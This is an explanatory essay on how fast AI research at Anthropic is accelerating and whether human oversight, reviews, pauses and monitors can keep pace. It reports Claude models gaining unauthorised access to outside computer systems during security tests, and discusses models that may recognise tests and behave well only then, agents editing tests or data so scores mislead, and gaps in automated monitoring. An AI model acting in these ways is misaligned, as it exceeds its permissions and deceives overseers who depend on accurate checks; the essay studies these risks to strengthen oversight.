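### How fast the research is running

The most detailed public measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had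 between March 2024 and October 2025.

This figure measures how quickly scores rise on an index that combines many benchmarks, not how much of the research AI systems do or how much of their work people check. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

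METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the earlier pace, instead of 1.9 times. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

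The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company reaches this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. That view is reasonable at a pace of 1.9 but would not be at 1.4.

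Other common measures are weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The amount of code produced can also be a misleading measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers what happens if research needs coding and other work, such as choosing experiments, in fixed proportions. If researchers start by spending half their time on each, even instant coding can at most double their code output. A larger rise would mean the proportions weren't fixed, and some of the extra code might contribute little to research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this analysis.

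### Reviews that arrive after newer models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If progress is running at twice its earlier pace, as much progress happened in those 16 weeks as used to happen in 32.

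A review can therefore fall further behind even if it takes the same amount of time. Suppose a review takes 16 weeks and each new model adds the same amount of drift.

| Time between models | How late the review is | Limit on correction strength in Model A | Settled drift must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 1 round | 1.00 | 1.0d |
| 8 weeks | 2 rounds | 0.62 | 1.6d |
| 4 weeks | 4 rounds | 0.35 | 2.9d |

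If shorter rounds each add proportionally less drift, the drift at the limit no longer rises, and in this example it falls somewhat. Either way, the limit on correction strength tightens, so a correction that worked well with slow rounds could cause oscillation with fast ones.

Detection can take even longer than review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet.

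Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts. In August, staff came across the missed transcripts while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January and gone undetected for about seven months. By then Anthropic was assessing the risks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

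The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People could not have done this review alone, because even one minute per flagged transcript would have taken more than 150,000 hours.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a search well. A method that caught 80% of such incidents would find all four 41% of the time, and one that caught half would find all four 6% of the time. These chances are higher if the search's designers had the known cases in mind. Claude might also miss problems in a transcript that another Claude model missed when producing it.

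These incidents show how long the first stage of oversight latency can last when there are too many records for people to read, but they don't show that training had made the models drift. The delay matters less for a fault that people can reverse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that can block an action, such as isolated computing environments and reviews of code changes. A blocking measure can stop a recognised fault before it does harm, but it also slows the work, so companies have a reason to leave more of the checking until later.

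### When AI systems choose the training data

Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler anticipated this situation in an early research agenda on "supervising AIs improving AIs". They wanted ways to track how a model's behaviour changes over many rounds in which AI systems shape their own training or that of their successors. They argued that changes to training data are riskier than changes to training algorithms, because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, whereas a new algorithm usually makes learning more efficient without favouring particular values.

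Pope and colleagues illustrated the risk with a model that cleans its successor's training data by removing texts it finds "factually implausible". If the model is slightly biased against a group, it will remove too many favourable texts about that group. Suppose the collection starts with equal numbers of favourable and hostile texts, and each round of cleaning removes 10% of the favourable ones and 5% of the hostile ones. After ten rounds, 63% of the remaining texts are hostile. This assumes the bias stays constant, but they expected it to grow, because each successor learns from the more hostile collection and then does the next cleaning.

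A person who inspected a few of the deletions would probably find each one defensible. People would have to compare the whole collection with the original to notice the problem. The same applies to writing style, which the agenda also predicted would reinforce itself. Creature metaphors in the output of OpenAI's models later spread in a similar way, through reused training examples.

Pope and colleagues also worried that a model's words could gradually change meaning over many rounds. This would directly damage oversight by making it harder for people to give feedback and check the reasons behind a model's decisions. They suggested anchoring concepts to stable outside references. They also distinguished satisfying people in a single interaction from staying aligned with them over many rounds, since a model can be good at satisfying people without any training signal that encourages it to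 stay aligned.

One of their reasons for concentrating on data is out of date. They wrote that language models were far from human level at AI research but already good at simple data work. AI systems now also help write training code and design experiments, so people have more kinds of change to review. The argument that algorithms rarely favour particular values may still hold, but it doesn't cover reward rules, which are often written as code and affect behaviour as directly as data does.

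### How delay limits self-improvement

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies a different effect of delay. Its model of AI capability growth has no term for drift, but it helps predict how much time people will have to review each new AI model.

Suppose a company makes a small, unexpected advance. Further progress becomes slightly harder, because the company has used up one of the easier improvements. After a delay τ, during which the company trains, tests and deploys a better model, the advance also makes research more productive. Burtsev compares these two effects with a single number:

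R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effect of the advance grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with a = 6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, which gives an R of 1.5, and the delay τ is half a year. If research within each cycle is extremely fast, a lead of one point becomes 1.5 points after six months and 2.25 after a year. The growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, and adding researchers or chips doesn't raise that limit unless the company also shortens the cycle or raises R. At the scenario's much slower initial pace of research, the same lead would grow by only about 4% a year. A company could therefore enter the self-amplifying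 phase well before anyone noticed an acceleration.

The formula can be applied to waiting periods, although Burtsev did not study them. The table assumes that R stays at 1.5 and that a wait adds its full length to the half-year cycle.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Highest growth of a lead in one year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 10 months |
| 14 days | 2.12 times | 11 months |
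| 60 days | 1.84 times | 14 months |
| 90 days | 1.72 times | 15 months |

The wait slows growth but leaves R unchanged, so advances still build on one another. Delay gives the overseers more time here because the improvement itself arrives late, whereas in Model A it weakens them because the correction arrives late.

A single company's restraint may not keep the whole industry below the threshold. Burtsev shows that several developers can each have an R below 1 and still amplify one another's progress. For example, if two similar companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from the other's advances, the combined value is 1.1.

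Nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ directly. Burtsev's four scenarios differ only in the assumed value of a, yet the time between the illustrative milestones of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence ranges from 53 years to less than six months. The scenarios help identify which quantities matter, but they are not useful for predicting dates.

### The case that self-improvement is lossy

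In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but a runaway loop also requires each generation to bring larger improvements than the last, without friction building up. Lambert thinks friction will build up, and that adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more waste and repetition.

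Lambert's main example is that AI systems can automate only narrow tasks. An agent can run experiments all night to lower one error measure, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when developers must avoid damaging the model's other abilities. In Burtsev's terms, much of this friction would lower χ, and diminishing returns would raise σ.

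After Lambert wrote in March 2026, METR found a marked acceleration and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding counts against the idea that friction had already become severe. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's main example, because METR measured progress mostly on well-specified tasks, where he also expects automation to work.

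One doubling of pace cannot settle the dispute either, because a one-time speed-up and a pace that doubles every year look the same in the first year. Suppose progress used to run at one unit a year and now runs at two. The next three years bring six units if the speed-up happened only once, and 14 (2 + 4 + 8) if the pace doubles again each year.

Slower progress would give people more calendar time, but it might not reduce the number of changes they have to judge. If agents run ten times as many experiments and most of them lead nowhere, reviewers face more code, data and results for every real improvement. Lossy self-improvement would therefore reduce latency, measured in generations of models, but it may lengthen the oversight interval.

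### What Anthropic's pauses would delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he announced two specific steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The first is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). It moves the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

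The second step is an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and allow a government agency to extend it substantially. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

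The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both steps, and Lifland reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the delayed training run with better methods.

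The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The table shows estimates for a rule that stays in force throughout the acceleration. The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They are not an independent check because that paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
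|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect stays modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day pledge wholly inadequate. The article assumes for the sake of argument that only six more generations remain before a critical level of capability, in which case the six waits would total 12 weeks.

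Amodei thinks a full stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

These forecasts estimate how much a pause delays later milestones, which is only part of its value for oversight. A company that uses six weeks to find and repair a fault before pretraining keeps that fault out of the next model, even if it hardly delays those milestones. If it finds and changes nothing, it gains a few days. The wait is closer to Beren Millidge's proposal for a pause between rounds, because it separates the end of one model's training from its use in building the next.

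### What would make a pause a correction

Anthropic gave two purposes for the pretraining delay, better security and better alignment. Better security makes the model's weights harder to steal but doesn't change how the model behaves, so it doesn't address drift. Improving alignment could correct drift if the company measures it and then reduces it.

A two-week wait is long enough for some checks. OpenAI's staff needed about two days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery after its release. But METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the January security incident stayed hidden for about seven months. A two-week wait would have ended long before METR's team finished or anyone discovered the incident, so in practice it favours automated tests and faults that people already know how to look for.

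Human reviewers should check the research done by AI agents as well as the finished model. If agents have filtered the data, written reward rules or edited the tests, a good test score may reflect those changes instead of good behaviour. Reviewers could keep a set of tests that no agent can alter, and run them on the new model and on a much older one. They could also sample the agents' decisions at random, including some that automated monitors did not flag.

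Somebody must then be able to act on the result. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, but the company went ahead because other results were good. Reviewers need the authority to extend a pause, reject data or send the model back for training, and they need time to repeat the measurements afterwards. A fixed end date makes this harder. Amodei's "at least" six weeks allows a longer delay, but a January start still gives staff a date to work towards.

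Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September about earlier, temporary changes of pace. He called them a good first step, but wanted companies to use the time for "serious preventative controls" and to make their slowdowns predictable and verifiable. Amodei's proposals for legislation would partly meet these aims. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government could block either step, so human judgement would come before the next round. Embedded evaluators, with roughly the same access as employees, would check that the safeguards worked as described.

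### Whether the checks would notice

METR has also examined how well Anthropic can rule out misalignment in its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

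Safety that depends on limited capability weakens with each more capable model. For oversight, this is worse than a safeguard that fails at a constant rate, because the company needs better checks just as the time between models is shrinking. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they based this on material missing from the public version of the company's report, so outside readers could not have discovered it.

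Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every check made during a pause. A longer pause would not help unless the reviewers could also examine something other than the model's behaviour.

Tools that read a model's internal activity may eventually speed up detection by flagging a suspicious intention before it leads to visible harm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey explained that a complete account of how models work internally had proved difficult, but that translating their internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors that it runs on models in everyday use.

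Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. A false alarm wastes reviewers' time, while a missed warning leaves the fault in place for the next round, and an incorrect translation could cause either. The team now focuses on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. By Cotra's naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within 12 months if the current acceleration compounds.
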